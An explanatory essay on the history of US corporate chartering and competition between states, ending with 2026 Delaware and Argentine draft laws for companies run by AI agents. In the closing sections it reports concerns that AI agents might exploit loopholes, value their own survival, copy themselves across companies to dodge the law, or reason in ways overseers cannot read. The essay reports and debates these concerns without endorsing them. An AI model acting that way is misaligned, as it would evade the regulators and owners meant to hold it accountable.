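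The bank's lawyers had asked for a stronger right. The Constitution gives the citizens of each state the privileges of citizens in the others, so they argued that the bank's shareholders could do in Alabama whatever Alabamians could do. Taney replied that the shareholders would then also have to accept a citizen's liabilities, which would make them partners liable for all the bank's debts.

From 1866, Virginia required insurance companies from other states to get a licence, which meant depositing $30,000 to $50,000 of bonds with the state treasurer. Samuel Paul, an agent for several New York insurers, sold a policy without a licence, and a court fined him $50. In *Paul v. Virginia* (1869), Justice Stephen Field upheld the conviction for the U.S. Supreme Court. He held that corporations were not citizens, so a host state could exclude them entirely, confine them to particular places or demand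 security from them. Otherwise, he argued, a state that chartered even one company for some purpose would have to admit "a flood of corporations from other States" in the same business, and could no longer limit their number or make them publish their affairs.

Writers on corporate law have often credited *Paul* with creating a national market for charters. The legal scholar Sarath Sanga disputes this in a 2022 article, *The Origins of the Market for Corporate Law*. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, he places *Paul* in a long line of cases that let states discriminate against foreign corporations. Field's opinion in the case supports this reading.

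States could not, however, exclude foreign corporations from interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Virginia won partly because Field did not regard insurance as interstate commerce. In *Pembina Consolidated Silver Mining Co. v. Pennsylvania* (1888), the U.S. Supreme Court again let a state set whatever conditions it chose for admitting a foreign corporation, except for business that was strictly interstate commerce. A state could therefore keep a foreign oil company from running a refinery or depot within its borders, but not from shipping oil to customers there.

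### New Jersey's holding companies

Few companies incorporated away from home before the last quarter of the nineteenth century. Lamoreaux and Novak (2017), in *Corporations and American Democracy*, explain that most large firms were banks, railways and utilities, which relied on special rights that states usually granted in the charter, such as the power to take land. Manufacturers did not need these rights. As they acquired factories in several states, they had more to gain from a charter with generous terms.

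New Jersey's corporation law was already permissive before 1888. Its general laws for manufacturers had not capped capital since at least 1846, and its 1875 law did not restrict a corporation's line of business, although it set a fifty-year term. In 1888 and 1889 the legislature let corporations hold shares in other corporations and set up a standard procedure for mergers.

These changes removed two obstacles to combining companies. Most states did not let a corporation buy another's shares, and a merger traditionally needed the consent of every shareholder. Lamoreaux (2023), in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*, points out that one dissenter could make a merger much more expensive. Suppose a refiner wanted to control a rival that had 1,000 shares with one vote each. Under the old rules, the owner of a single share could block a merger. With a New Jersey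 charter, the refiner could buy 501 shares and choose the rival's directors.

New Jersey taxed corporations on the share capital they were authorised to issue, so the biggest mergers brought in the most money. In *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929*, Grandy (1989) describes the state as trading looser law for incorporation fees and franchise taxes, which are annual taxes on holding a charter. According to Verstein (2025), in *The Corporate Census*, Grandy found that this income rose both in dollars and as a share of the state's budget. He also reports that half of the companies then called industrial trusts had New Jersey charters.

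The sugar trust was one of the first to move. New York's corporations had no power to join a trust, but New Jersey let a single corporation own a whole group of companies. After the North River judgment, the trust's owners formed the American Sugar Refining Company in New Jersey in January 1891. The next year, the company bought four Philadelphia refineries with its own shares, which gave it about 98% of the country's sugar refining capacity.

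Standard Oil took until 1899 to bring its companies under a holding company. That year, Standard Oil of New Jersey raised its authorised capital from $10 million to $110 million and exchanged the new shares for shares in the group's other companies. The group then no longer needed the trust agreement that Ohio's court had barred.

New York could have used its power under *Paul* to keep the new sugar company out, but that would have risked closing the company's large refineries in Brooklyn and putting their employees out of work.

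### Delaware and the laws of 1913

Delaware's constitution of 1897 banned special charters, and in 1899 the legislature passed a general law modelled on New Jersey's but with lower fees. The law's promoters included lawyers who planned to earn money by helping out-of-state companies incorporate and acting as their local agents. West Virginia, Maryland, Maine and New York also loosened their laws to attract or keep companies.

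Meanwhile, many people in New Jersey had come to dislike its reputation as the home of the trusts. Voters elected Woodrow Wilson governor in 1910, and in 1913 the legislature passed seven antitrust acts, known as the Seven Sisters, that largely reversed the changes of 1888 and 1889. They restricted mergers and price discrimination. The state's income from charters fell, and the legislature repealed the restrictions in 1917.

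*Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* (2025) retells the standard account, in which the Seven Sisters laws drove companies from New Jersey to Delaware. If that were right, it would be strong evidence that a state can't restrict its corporations without losing them.

The evidence for an exodus from New Jersey is weaker than textbooks suggest. In a 2022 article, Sanga uses data on where companies incorporated to challenge the claim that the acts caused a mass migration, and dates the start of New Jersey's decline to before 1913. Charles Yablon argues that New Jersey's share of new incorporations was already falling in 1899, as other states copied its law and undercut its fees. Verstein notes that Grandy calls the fall in franchise tax revenue "drastic" but does not say how large it was. Grandy's other sign of decline is that corporation fees later made up less than 20% of New Jersey's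 budget, but Delaware was getting only 15.8% of its revenue from incorporations around the time Grandy wrote.

Verstein built a database of more than 100 million business formations, covering both corporations and limited liability companies (a newer form that is not a corporation). It shows New Jersey ahead of Delaware until the mid-1980s. A later draft, *The Corporate Census* (2026), moves the date to the late 1980s. But this count weights a corner shop and Standard Oil equally, and limits on size were aimed at companies like Standard Oil. So New Jersey could have lost many large companies and still led in the total.

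The 1913 acts probably made an existing decline somewhat worse. They cost the state revenue and may have led founders of large new companies to choose Delaware. But there is little sign that existing companies left in large numbers, and Delaware had offered much the same law for less money since 1899.

*Network Effects in Corporate Governance* (Sanga 2020) helps explain why New Jersey did not recover its position among large companies after it repealed the acts. Sanga followed more than 22,000 public companies from 1930 to 2010 and used an unexpected legal change that eventually raised Delaware's share of them from 30% to 74%. Most of the increase came from companies copying those that had already chosen Delaware, not from the legal change itself. Companies have good reasons to choose a popular state, because its judges and lawyers are experienced and investors know its rules. Sanga also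 estimates that companies would be five times as likely to move in response to a given legal change if switching cost nothing.

His data start too late to test what happened in 1913, but they suggest that a state with an established lead can make its law somewhat stricter without losing most of its companies. If a strict state later relaxes its law, the companies that left may take a long time to return. Recent experience fits this, as the 2026 draft finds that 2025 was one of Delaware's strongest years, although several well-known companies have left for Nevada and Texas.

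### How far other states followed

Brandeis believed that competition for charters had forced the large industrial states to give up their limits on corporations. Lamoreaux thinks historians have greatly exaggerated this race to the bottom. Most states loosened their laws only gradually and kept many of their rules. In 1889, the year New Jersey finished opening its law to holding companies, Wyoming's constitution confined each corporation to one general line of business.

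One reason is that only small states could profit much from selling charters. Charter fees of $500,000 a year would equal half the budget of a state that spends $1 million, but only 2.5% of the budget of a state that spends $20 million. Lamoreaux favours another explanation for the changes in large states, and credits it to the legal historian Harwell Wells. Businesses had grown, and legislators wanted laws that suited them. Michigan's governor had given both reasons in 1921.

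Some legal scholars, notably Roberta Romano, think competition between states improves corporate law. They expect investors to pay less for shares in a company whose home state lets directors cheat them, which gives a company that wants to raise money a reason to choose a state with good law. This is plausible for rules that protect shareholders, but a capital cap or a purpose clause was often meant to protect everyone else. Investors would not pay more for a company because it could not grow into a monopoly, and they might well pay less. Even if competition produces good rules for shareholders, it will tend to remove limits that benefit the public at shareholders' expense.

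### Regulation outside the charter

Lamoreaux and Novak argue that when charter limits weakened, legislatures still tried to control corporations but relied more on general laws about what businesses did. These laws applied to a company regardless of where it was chartered.

The idea that states could regulate companies by general law, and not only through their charters, was older than the trusts. In 1849 Vermont required railways to fence their lines and build cattle guards at farm crossings. The Rutland and Burlington Railroad refused to pay for this because its 1843 charter contained no such requirement. In *Thorpe v. Rutland and Burlington Railroad* (1855), the state's chief justice, Isaac Redfield, held that a charter did not exempt a company from laws passed for public safety and welfare. Vermont could therefore enforce the requirement without amending the charter or proving that the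 company had broken it.

Antitrust law used the same approach on a larger scale. At least thirteen states had antitrust laws by July 1890, when Congress passed the Sherman Act, and by 1929 all but eight states had such a law or an anti-monopoly clause in their constitutions. Delaware and New Jersey were among the states that were slow to act. In 1904 the Supreme Court used the Sherman Act to break up Northern Securities, a New Jersey holding company that controlled two competing railways. In 1911 it ordered Standard Oil of New Jersey to give up its shares in 33 other companies. New Jersey law had allowed both companies to hold those shares, but this did not protect them from federal law.

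Other general laws took over more of the functions that charters had once served. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 regulated railway rates, which legislatures had often regulated through charters. The Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 made companies that sold shares to the public disclose their finances, as many early general incorporation laws had tried to do with annual reports. A New York company could not avoid either securities law by reincorporating in Delaware. *The statutory foundations of corporate capitalism, 1865-1900* suggests that Congress had more reason to build national agencies once the states had weakened their own control.

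No general law replaced the charter limits on a company's total size, range of businesses or lifespan. A capital cap applied to a company even if it treated its competitors fairly, whereas antitrust law punished conduct that harmed competition. In 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up United States Steel, another New Jersey corporation, and said that the law did not make mere size an offence.

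### Putting conditions on foreign corporations

States could try to restore charter limits by applying them to out-of-state corporations as well as their own. Lamoreaux finds that most states required out-of-state corporations to obey the same laws as domestic ones, and also taxed them. A company chartered in New Jersey therefore still had to follow some of a host state's rules, but in practice it could often keep the capital and structure that its own charter allowed.

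Texas went furthest. It cancelled the business permit of the Waters-Pierce Oil Company, a Missouri corporation allied with Standard Oil, for breaking the state's antitrust law, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the cancellation in 1900. The company reorganised, assured Texas that it was independent and got a new permit. Texas later discovered that Standard Oil still controlled the company, and in 1909 the Supreme Court upheld more than $1.6 million in penalties against it. The journalist Herbert Casson wrote in 1908 that the southwestern states had made the giant trust "an outlaw".

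These cases had become rarer by the 1920s. Lamoreaux and Novak attribute this to the damage a state could do to its own economy by excluding a company that operated nationwide. In her later chapter, Lamoreaux stresses local politics instead. The states where companies had invested most in factories were the most likely to cut back their prosecutions, while Western states, where farmers had more political influence, kept prosecuting for longer. She argues that if companies could always defeat a state by threatening to leave, the states with the most invested in factories should have been the boldest, since a refinery is hard to move.

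Both explanations could be right. A state with many refineries can fine the company that owns them without much fear that the company will leave, but the state will also have more workers, suppliers and shareholders who oppose the fine. Excluding the company from the state would hurt the same people.

The Supreme Court also narrowed the states' power. In 1910 it stopped Kansas from basing Western Union's fee for doing local business on the company's entire capital, most of which the company used elsewhere. A host state could still regulate what a company did within its borders, but it had a harder time using admission to control the size of the whole company.

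### Agreement among the states

If every state had kept the same cap on capital, no company could have escaped it by incorporating in another state. But each small state had a reason to stay out of an agreement to keep a common cap. If 44 of the 45 states that existed in 1900 had adopted a $10 million cap, the remaining state could have chartered every company that wanted more capital and collected the fees. Its potential gain would have grown with each state that joined the agreement. A binding compact might also have needed the consent of Congress.

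Lawyers tried to make state laws more alike. A national body of state commissioners published a Uniform Business Corporation Act in 1928, but only a handful of states adopted it. The Model Business Corporation Act, which the American Bar Association's experts first published in 1950, did much better. Verstein finds that it now governs five times as many corporations as Delaware's law. But its drafters wanted to give businesses a modern and flexible law, and it sets no cap on capital. States found it much easier to agree on permissive rules, since a state that adopted them had little reason to fear losing companies.

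### A national charter

Congress could have ended the competition by making large companies get their charters from the federal government. It had already let bankers incorporate under federal law through the National Banking Acts of 1863 and 1864, mainly because the government needed to sell bonds during the Civil War. Few state banks switched until Congress put a 10% tax on their notes, and state banking later recovered as deposits became more important than notes. The example suggests that few companies would take a strict national charter unless it were compulsory or came with a large advantage.

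| Year | Proposal | Which companies it covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1904 | James Garfield, the federal Commissioner of Corporations, proposed a federal licence that the government could withdraw | Corporations trading between states |
| 1910 | President William Howard Taft proposed a federal charter with limits on issuing shares and on owning other companies | Those that chose to apply |
| 1937–38 | Senators Joseph O'Mahoney and William Borah proposed a federal licence | Corporations trading between states |
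| 2018 | Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a compulsory federal charter | Those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue |

Garfield's and Taft's proposals faced opponents who disagreed with each other. Defenders of the states did not want to lose control of corporations to Washington, and many businesses did not want a stronger regulator. Some critics of the trusts feared that a federal charter would protect big companies from hostile states like Texas. Taft gave them reason to, since he wanted to protect federal corporations from undue state interference. It was also unclear whether Congress could regulate a manufacturer's internal affairs. In 1895 the Supreme Court had ruled that the Sherman Act did not reach the sugar company's purchase of the Philadelphia refineries, because manufacturing was not commerce.

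In 1914 Congress instead passed the Clayton Act, which restricted anticompetitive mergers, and created the Federal Trade Commission. These laws dealt with the most urgent complaints about trusts and left chartering to the states. The O'Mahoney–Borah bill also failed to pass. Business groups opposed it, the securities laws had already met some of the demand for reform, and in 1938 Congress set up a committee to study economic concentration. Lamoreaux and Novak, drawing on work by the legal scholar Daniel Crane, note that these later campaigns lacked a national emergency like the one that led to the banking acts.

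Warren's Accountable Capitalism Act would have required directors of the largest companies to consider workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. Employees would have elected at least 40% of each board. These companies would have needed the approval of 75% of their shareholders and 75% of their directors to spend money on politics. A state attorney general could have asked the federal government to revoke the charter of a company that repeatedly and seriously broke the law.

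The bill never left committee. Republicans controlled both houses of Congress, and critics said it would take power from companies' owners. The bill also had less in common with the old charters than its form suggests, since it would not have limited a company's size, purpose or lifespan. Congress could have added such limits, but a national charter does not have to be strict. Canada's federal company law readily allowed companies to combine during that country's own merger wave.

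A national charter would stop a company from playing one state off against another, but its founders could still incorporate abroad. Congress would then have to put conditions on foreign companies that did business in the United States, much as Virginia did with New York's insurers.

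## Draft laws of 2026 for companies run by AI

Delaware has sold charters to founders from other states since 1899. In June 2026 a state committee proposed that it offer a new kind of company managed by an AI agent. In May, Argentina's government had sent its Congress a bill that would let a company operate without human shareholders.

### What existing law allows

An owner can already let software run a business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna has decided on stock, prices and hiring since April 2026. The people who set it up are still accountable for it.

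The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that a founder could leave software in control of a company with no people in it. The founder forms a limited liability company (LLC) and becomes its only member, the legal term for an LLC's owner. The founder then signs an operating agreement that commits the company to follow the software's instructions, and resigns. If the company survives without members, the software controls a legal entity that can own property and sign contracts.

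In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) repeat a similar claim from a 2023 essay in *Science*. John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai, co-wrote that essay, which found nothing in several states' laws that clearly stops an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge.

The weak point in Bayern's plan is the resignation, because many states dissolve an LLC that has had no members for a set period. A founder might try to avoid this by having two such companies own each other, but a court could well reject this arrangement. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, thought an AI agent probably could not start an LLC by itself because of the "human touches" in the state's rules, according to Government Technology. A human could still start one for it.

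Wyoming and the Marshall Islands also recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, whose members govern them through software on a blockchain. Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* points out that these forms still assume a human is involved at some point.

Other states have passed laws that deny AI legal personhood, so an AI system cannot hold rights or owe duties in its own name. Idaho did this in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. But an AI agent can run a company without being a legal person. If the company owns the bank account and signs the lease, the software that makes its decisions needs no rights of its own. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would address this gap by barring AI systems from serving as a company's officers, directors or managers.

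Delaware's draft relies on the same gap. It treats an AI agent as a "person" only in the agent's role as manager, while the company owns the property and owes the debts.

### Getting into Delaware's sandbox

In 2025 Delaware's legislature passed a resolution that gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to draft a law, Delaware News reported. The commission set up a subcommittee to design a test of AI agents in corporate governance, according to its *Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission Annual Report 2025* (2025). In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban posted that some state should let anyone form a company using an AI agent and a digital currency. Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!", Spotlight Delaware reported.

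The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (draft of 2 June 2026) would create the "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. An AIC could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary programme in which the state supervises a new kind of business and waives some of the usual rules.

A committee would decide on each application, and applicants would have to apply separately for each thing they wanted to test. The committee's ten voting members would include the Secretary of State as chair, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two lawyers and two people with AI experience, and the Secretary of State would appoint the other two. Approval would require six votes. Four legislators would attend without a vote.

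Only a company or other organisation formed in Delaware could apply. It would have to describe the test, its benefits to the public, its risks and how it would end, list the state laws it wanted waived, and swear that it could switch off the AI agent. The committee could waive a law only if the agency that enforces it agreed, and could not waive criminal or consumer protection law.

The committee would normally have 30 days to decide. It would ask whether the applicant understood the risks and could run and end the test while protecting the businesses that dealt with the AIC. The draft does not require the committee to refuse a test that offers the public nothing, so its standard is much lower than the one New York's Council of Revision set in 1785.

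Applicants could not appeal against the committee's decision. Nobody could appeal against a legislature's refusal of a special charter either, but legislators debated in public. The committee would have to keep applicants' records confidential, and the draft exempts them from the state's freedom of information law. The public would see each AIC's founding certificate and a final report on the programme. This secrecy is a weakness in a system that gives a few officials wide discretion, as New York's experience with bank charters showed. The draft does limit the fee to roughly what the programme costs, so the state could not profit from the applications themselves.

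An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", and the draft's definition of that word leaves out individuals. Read literally, the draft would let an AIC sell to companies but not to ordinary shoppers, so Andon Market could not become an AIC.

### A purpose clause with teeth

An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, but its certificate would need a "reasonably detailed description" of its business, which ordinary Delaware corporations no longer have to give. An AIC would have only the powers necessary or convenient for its stated purpose, so the draft revives the old purpose clause.

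The Secretary of State could order an AIC dissolved for going outside its purpose. A creditor, the Secretary of State or the Attorney General could also ask Delaware's business court, the Court of Chancery, to dissolve it. The AIC's owner, its single member, normally would not owe the company's debts, but would become liable after allowing business that the member "knew or should have known" was outside the purpose.

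Suppose an AIC registers to buy office supplies for other companies, but its AI agent starts trading shares and loses $3 million that the company does not have. The agent would have had to record every trade in a log that the member could read. If the trading went on for months, the member would struggle to claim ignorance, and the creditors could try to collect from the member. The purpose clause helped a company escape a contract in *Ashbury*, but here it would give creditors a reason to enforce the limit.

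The member could, however, amend the statement of purpose at any time by filing a new one. If the member added share trading first, the Secretary of State could still shut the test down for going beyond the approved application. But the trading would be within the AIC's stated purpose, so the member might avoid personal liability for it. Legislators could close this loophole by requiring the committee to approve amendments.

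The draft also leaves open whether a contract outside an AIC's purpose is valid. It lacks the rule in Delaware's general corporation law that would settle the question, and it presumes that outsiders know everything in an AIC's public filings. A supplier could therefore be unable to enforce its contract, as Riche was, although a court might find a way to protect it.

Many legal rules depend on what someone knew or intended, which is difficult to prove about software. The draft therefore presumes that an AI agent knows any fact it holds or can derive from its training, and that it intends its actions and their reasonably foreseeable consequences. Someone suing an AIC for fraud would not have to begin by proving what happened inside the model.

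### Minimum capital and the single member

The draft sets no maximum capital, but the Secretary of State would set a minimum, which an AIC would have to hold in cash or assets it could quickly turn into cash. Its total assets would also have to exceed its debts and possible debts by more than the minimum. If the minimum were $100,000 and an AIC's debts and possible debts came to $300,000, it would need more than $400,000 of assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or assets it could quickly turn into cash. It would also have to be able to pay its debts on time and have enough capital for its business. It could not pay the member a dividend that left it below these requirements.

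An AIC could have only one member, who would put in the starting money and add more whenever the company fell short. Creditors could sue to make the member pay. This rule could undo much of the limited liability the draft offers.

Suppose an AIC with $500,000 and no debts causes an accident that leaves it owing $2 million. If it were an ordinary LLC, the victim could normally collect only the $500,000. But if the AIC has a $100,000 minimum, it would need more than $2.1 million of assets to meet the requirements again. Read literally, the draft would make the member put in more than $1.6 million, and the victim would then recover the full $2 million.

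The drafters probably didn't intend that, because the draft also frees the member from personal liability for the AIC's debts. Its principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that this liability shield was the incentive for joining. A court would have to reconcile the two rules. The member could also be another company with no money to pay the victim. The draft asks for proof of the member's finances at the time of the application but does not clearly require the member to stay solvent.

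People who act through an agent are normally responsible for what the agent does on their behalf. The draft would also stop a claimant from using that rule alone to hold an AIC's member liable if the AIC met the capital requirements when the harm occurred. If the AIC had too little capital, the claimant could make the argument but would still have to prove it.

The member could not withdraw and leave the software in control, as Bayern's founder does. An AIC with no member would have to dissolve, and a member that went bankrupt or closed down would automatically lose its membership. Unlike Blackstone's corporations, an AIC could not outlast its member unless someone else took over the membership first.

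### How an AIC would end

The test would have to finish within 24 months of registration. The draft allows no renewal, so Delaware could not sell extensions as Parliament did to the Bank of England. The programme would close 30 months after it started, so an AIC that registered a year after the start would have only 18 months.

The AIC, though, would have "perpetual duration". When the test ended, it would have to stop offering what it was testing, but the draft does not automatically dissolve it. The act would expire 36 months after becoming law unless the legislature extended it. The draft gives some claimants three years to sue after an AIC publishes notice that it has dissolved. Those three years would always run past the act's expiry date, and the draft does not specify what would happen to the claims. Courts faced a similar gap when nineteenth-century charters expired, and other Delaware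 law might fill this one.

The Secretary of State could close an AIC much sooner, on reasonable grounds to believe that its member had broken the law or was about to do something "harmful to the interests of this State". The member could appeal only to the committee, which the Secretary of State chairs. Unlike quo warranto, this kind of closure would not need a court's approval.

| Older limit | Delaware draft | Does it return? |
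|---|---|---|
| Legislature approves each company | Committee approves each test | Yes, in a new form |
| Purpose clause | Detailed statement, which the member can amend | Yes |
| No banking without a special charter | No banking | Yes |
| Capital cap | None | No |
| Minimum capital, especially for banks | Amount set by the Secretary of State | Yes |
| Limits on debt | Assets must exceed debts by more than the minimum capital | Partly |
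| Limits on land and on shares in other companies | None | No |
| Fixed term, often 20 years | 24 months for the test, none for the company | Partly |
| Several founders (five in New York in 1811) | Exactly one member | No |
| Reservation clause | Legislature can amend or repeal the act for every AIC | Yes |
| Quo warranto | Secretary of State can order dissolution without a court | Yes, in a stronger form |

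The main limits missing from the draft are those on size. A member could start an AIC with $1 million and later add $1 billion without a new application, as long as the business stayed within its purpose and the approved test. The committee could attach conditions to an approval, including a cap, but the draft does not require it to. The draft bars one AIC from being the member of another, but does not expressly stop an AIC from owning an ordinary LLC that becomes the member of a second AIC. The committee would have to catch that when it considered the second application.

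### The case for the draft

Supporters argue that AI agents are already doing business, so the state should make someone answerable for them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, pointed out in June that Morgan Stanley was giving AI agents access to stock trading platforms. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue in their article that an AIC gives harmed people a definite target to sue, with capital behind it and a log of what happened. They doubt that a ban would work, and warn that the business would instead move offshore or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

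The logs and capital requirements improve on an LLC that an owner has handed over to software. The argument that an AIC gives people someone to sue is weaker, because the owner of an AI agent is often an obvious defendant already. If a wealthy company uses an agent directly, people can usually hold the company to the contracts that the agent makes. An AIC would put another company between them and the owner, perhaps one with much less money. Founders who want anonymity would be unlikely to apply for a sandbox that inspects their records, so it would mostly attract those who were already willing to accept supervision.

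The draft's supporters also have an interest in its success. Stan (2026) notes in *Delaware AIC* that the official who would run the programme promoted it with the founder of the firm building it. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework for companies to take part.

Delaware already collects more than $2 billion a year from companies, about a third of its revenue. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new form of company would be a "huge benefit". Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so even 10,000 of them would add only $10 million, about 0.5% of what companies pay now, and a sandbox with individual approvals would have far fewer. The money would matter only if Delaware later made the AIC permanent, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to do if the tests go well.

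It is still unclear what the companies would do. Zeberkiewicz said an AIC could do anything a company can. When a reporter asked whether that included running a small nuclear power plant, he said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would try it. The committee could reject such an application, but its main test concerns the businesses that trade with the AIC. Those businesses, unlike the plant's neighbours, would be warned that they were dealing with a temporary experiment.

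### The congressional inquiry

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the plan. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that he wanted details of safety assessments and the industry's involvement, and warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI. In a news release that Targeted News Service carried, he raised concerns about the plan's potential for harm and its lack of transparency. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the liability shield seemed too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough.

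Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. A federal law would be a much bigger obstacle than opposition from another state, because Congress can override state law on interstate commerce.

According to Quinn, the draft had not reached the legislature by 19 November. *Delaware Wants to Let AI Run Companies* (Clark, 2026) still described it as a proposal on 1 December. Cyndie Romer, a state representative on the subcommittee, expects the legislature to take it up in 2027. The bill includes a new tax, so passing it would require votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

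### Argentina's "non-human corporations"

Argentina's bill would replace the general companies law in force since 1972. President Javier Milei's government presented it as part of a plan to attract technology investment, along with low corporate taxes and no regulation of AI itself. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes a new category of company run by AI agents or robots. These companies could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional.

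Under the version sent to Congress in May, even the most autonomous type of company, modelled on a DAO, would still need a human legal representative for any act that requires a person's signature. A human promoter would have unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. The company would also need a human compliance officer where anti-money-laundering rules applied.

The promoter's liability might not help people who dealt with the company later. If the promoter rented servers to start the company, their owner could presumably pursue the promoter for the rent. It is much less clear that a customer whom the AI agent cheated three years later could also pursue the promoter. Delaware's draft would require the member to keep the AIC funded for as long as the company existed.

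The accounts of the Argentine bill mention no approval committee, capital cap or fixed term. On those points the bill looks like the later general incorporation laws, from which legislatures had dropped most of the limits. But even the loosest of those laws were written for companies with owners.

### Milei and Harari

Milei made his case in the *Financial Times*, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari answered him there. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework* summarises the exchange. Harari worried mainly about accountability, because a court can imprison a human executive but not an AI system. An AI system might therefore take risks or exploit loopholes that would frighten a person. He also feared that AI-run companies could gain political influence with no human responsible for their actions.

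Milei replied that companies cannot go to prison either, but courts already punish them by fining them, seizing their assets or dissolving them. He argued that these penalties would also deter an AI agent that valued its survival or resources, and that such an agent might even behave more predictably than a person, citing the rule-bound robots in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*. He added that people also exploit loopholes, and nobody abolishes corporations because of it. He thought legal recognition would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, since the authorities would have a known entity to monitor and punish.

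Milei is right that companies respond to fines, but largely because people lose money or their jobs when the company pays. A company with no shareholders and no human managers would have no such people. His argument then depends entirely on the AI agent caring about the company's survival, which a legislature can't assume. Asimov's stories are a poor guide too, since many of them are about his rules for robots going wrong.

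Milei had compared his plan to the Dutch East India Company. Harari pointed out that the company burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and then ruled the region as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires could become a "new Batavia", after the city the company built on the site. The example suits Harari better, because the Dutch company had human directors and a charter with a fixed term, and neither prevented the conquest.

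Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, sided with Harari and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. That is a good argument against giving rights to an agent, but a weaker one against allowing a company to use an agent as its manager.

The Argentine Senate began debating the bill in committee in June, and Federico Sturzenegger, the deregulation minister, defended it there. *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* (Muñoz, 2026) lists objections about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. According to *Senado* (Ybarra, 2026), the bill then stalled until the government's allies revived it on 11 August.

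Eight days later the government gave way on the point Harari had stressed. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that AI companies would now be legally required to have a responsible person. La Arena's *Bensusán cuestionó sociedades de IA* (2026) reports that the committee's vice-chair, Daniel Bensusán, still objected that it could be hard to establish who should answer for any harm. The bill was still in committee on 20 August, and its progress by December is unclear.

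## Whether charter limits would constrain AI-run firms

Most objections to the Delaware and Argentine bills concern AI agents that cheat or harm someone. Another worry is that, even if every AI agent obeys its owner, owners who reinvest nearly everything they earn could come to hold most of the wealth, and with it most of the political influence. The majority would then need some way to stop them.

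### How the growth worry works

Suppose a group of owners starts with 1% of a country's wealth and reinvests all its profits, so its wealth grows by 10% a year. Everyone else spends most of what they earn, and their wealth grows by 3% a year. After *n* years, the ratio of the group's wealth to everyone else's is 1/99 × (1.10/1.03)ⁿ. The group would own more than half of all wealth after about 70 years. If AI agents raised the group's growth rate to 30% a year, this would take about 20 years.

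Real owners would probably do less well than this. They spend money, pay taxes and divide their fortunes among heirs, and a group that already owns half the economy can't keep increasing its wealth much faster than the economy grows. But AI would remove one old limit on a firm's growth. An AI-run firm can copy its agents as it expands, instead of having to find, pay and supervise more managers.

American companies can also spend money on elections. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) points out that an AI agent running a company would be able to do the same. If the agent obeys its owner, the extra influence belongs to the owner. A majority that wanted to limit such firms would therefore have a better chance if it acted before their owners could easily outspend it.

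### Purpose, size and term

A purpose clause would restrict an AI-run firm's lines of business but not its size. A firm chartered to sell office supplies could not start trading shares, but it could grow until it supplied every office in the country. Its owner could also charter another firm for each new business.

Rivals might notice an unauthorised business, but a regulator would probably need the AI agent's records to detect it early. *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026) reports that an agent's reasoning logs could amount to millions or billions of documents. A regulator could search them with its own AI system, but some developers are training models to reason in ways that are harder for people to read.

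A size cap would address the concern about growth most directly, provided that it covered total assets and not only share capital, which was all the old caps covered. To enforce it, the regulator would need reliable accounts, but a firm's most valuable asset might be software it wrote itself, which has no market price. The firm could also stay under the cap by renting its computers and buildings. The simplest way for its owner to avoid the cap would be to split the firm into several.

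A fixed term would be the easiest limit to check, because anyone can read the date on the register. But it would do little to reduce the owner's wealth, because the owner could move the business to a new company. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki 2018) describes this method. An AI-run firm could move its software at once, whereas a conventional business would also have to move its staff, although some of the AI-run firm's contracts and licences might still need the other party's consent. A term would matter more if the state could refuse to charter a successor, but officials would then have to recognise that the new company was a successor.

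### The price of splitting a firm

Suppose the law caps each company's assets at $1 million. An owner with $1 billion of assets would need 1,000 companies. If each costs $500 to register, the total is $500,000, or 0.05% of the assets. That percentage is the same however rich the owner is, because it equals the fee divided by the cap.

| Cap per company | Companies needed for $1 billion | Cost at $500 each | Share of assets |
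|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 100 | $50,000 | 0.005% |
| $1 million | 1,000 | $500,000 | 0.05% |
| $100,000 | 10,000 | $5 million | 0.5% |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | $50 million | 5% |

A legislature could make splitting expensive with a very low cap, but a $10,000 cap would stop most restaurants from buying a kitchen. It could instead keep the $1 million cap and raise the fee to $50,000. That would also cost the billionaire 5%, but someone opening a corner shop would have to pay the same $50,000.

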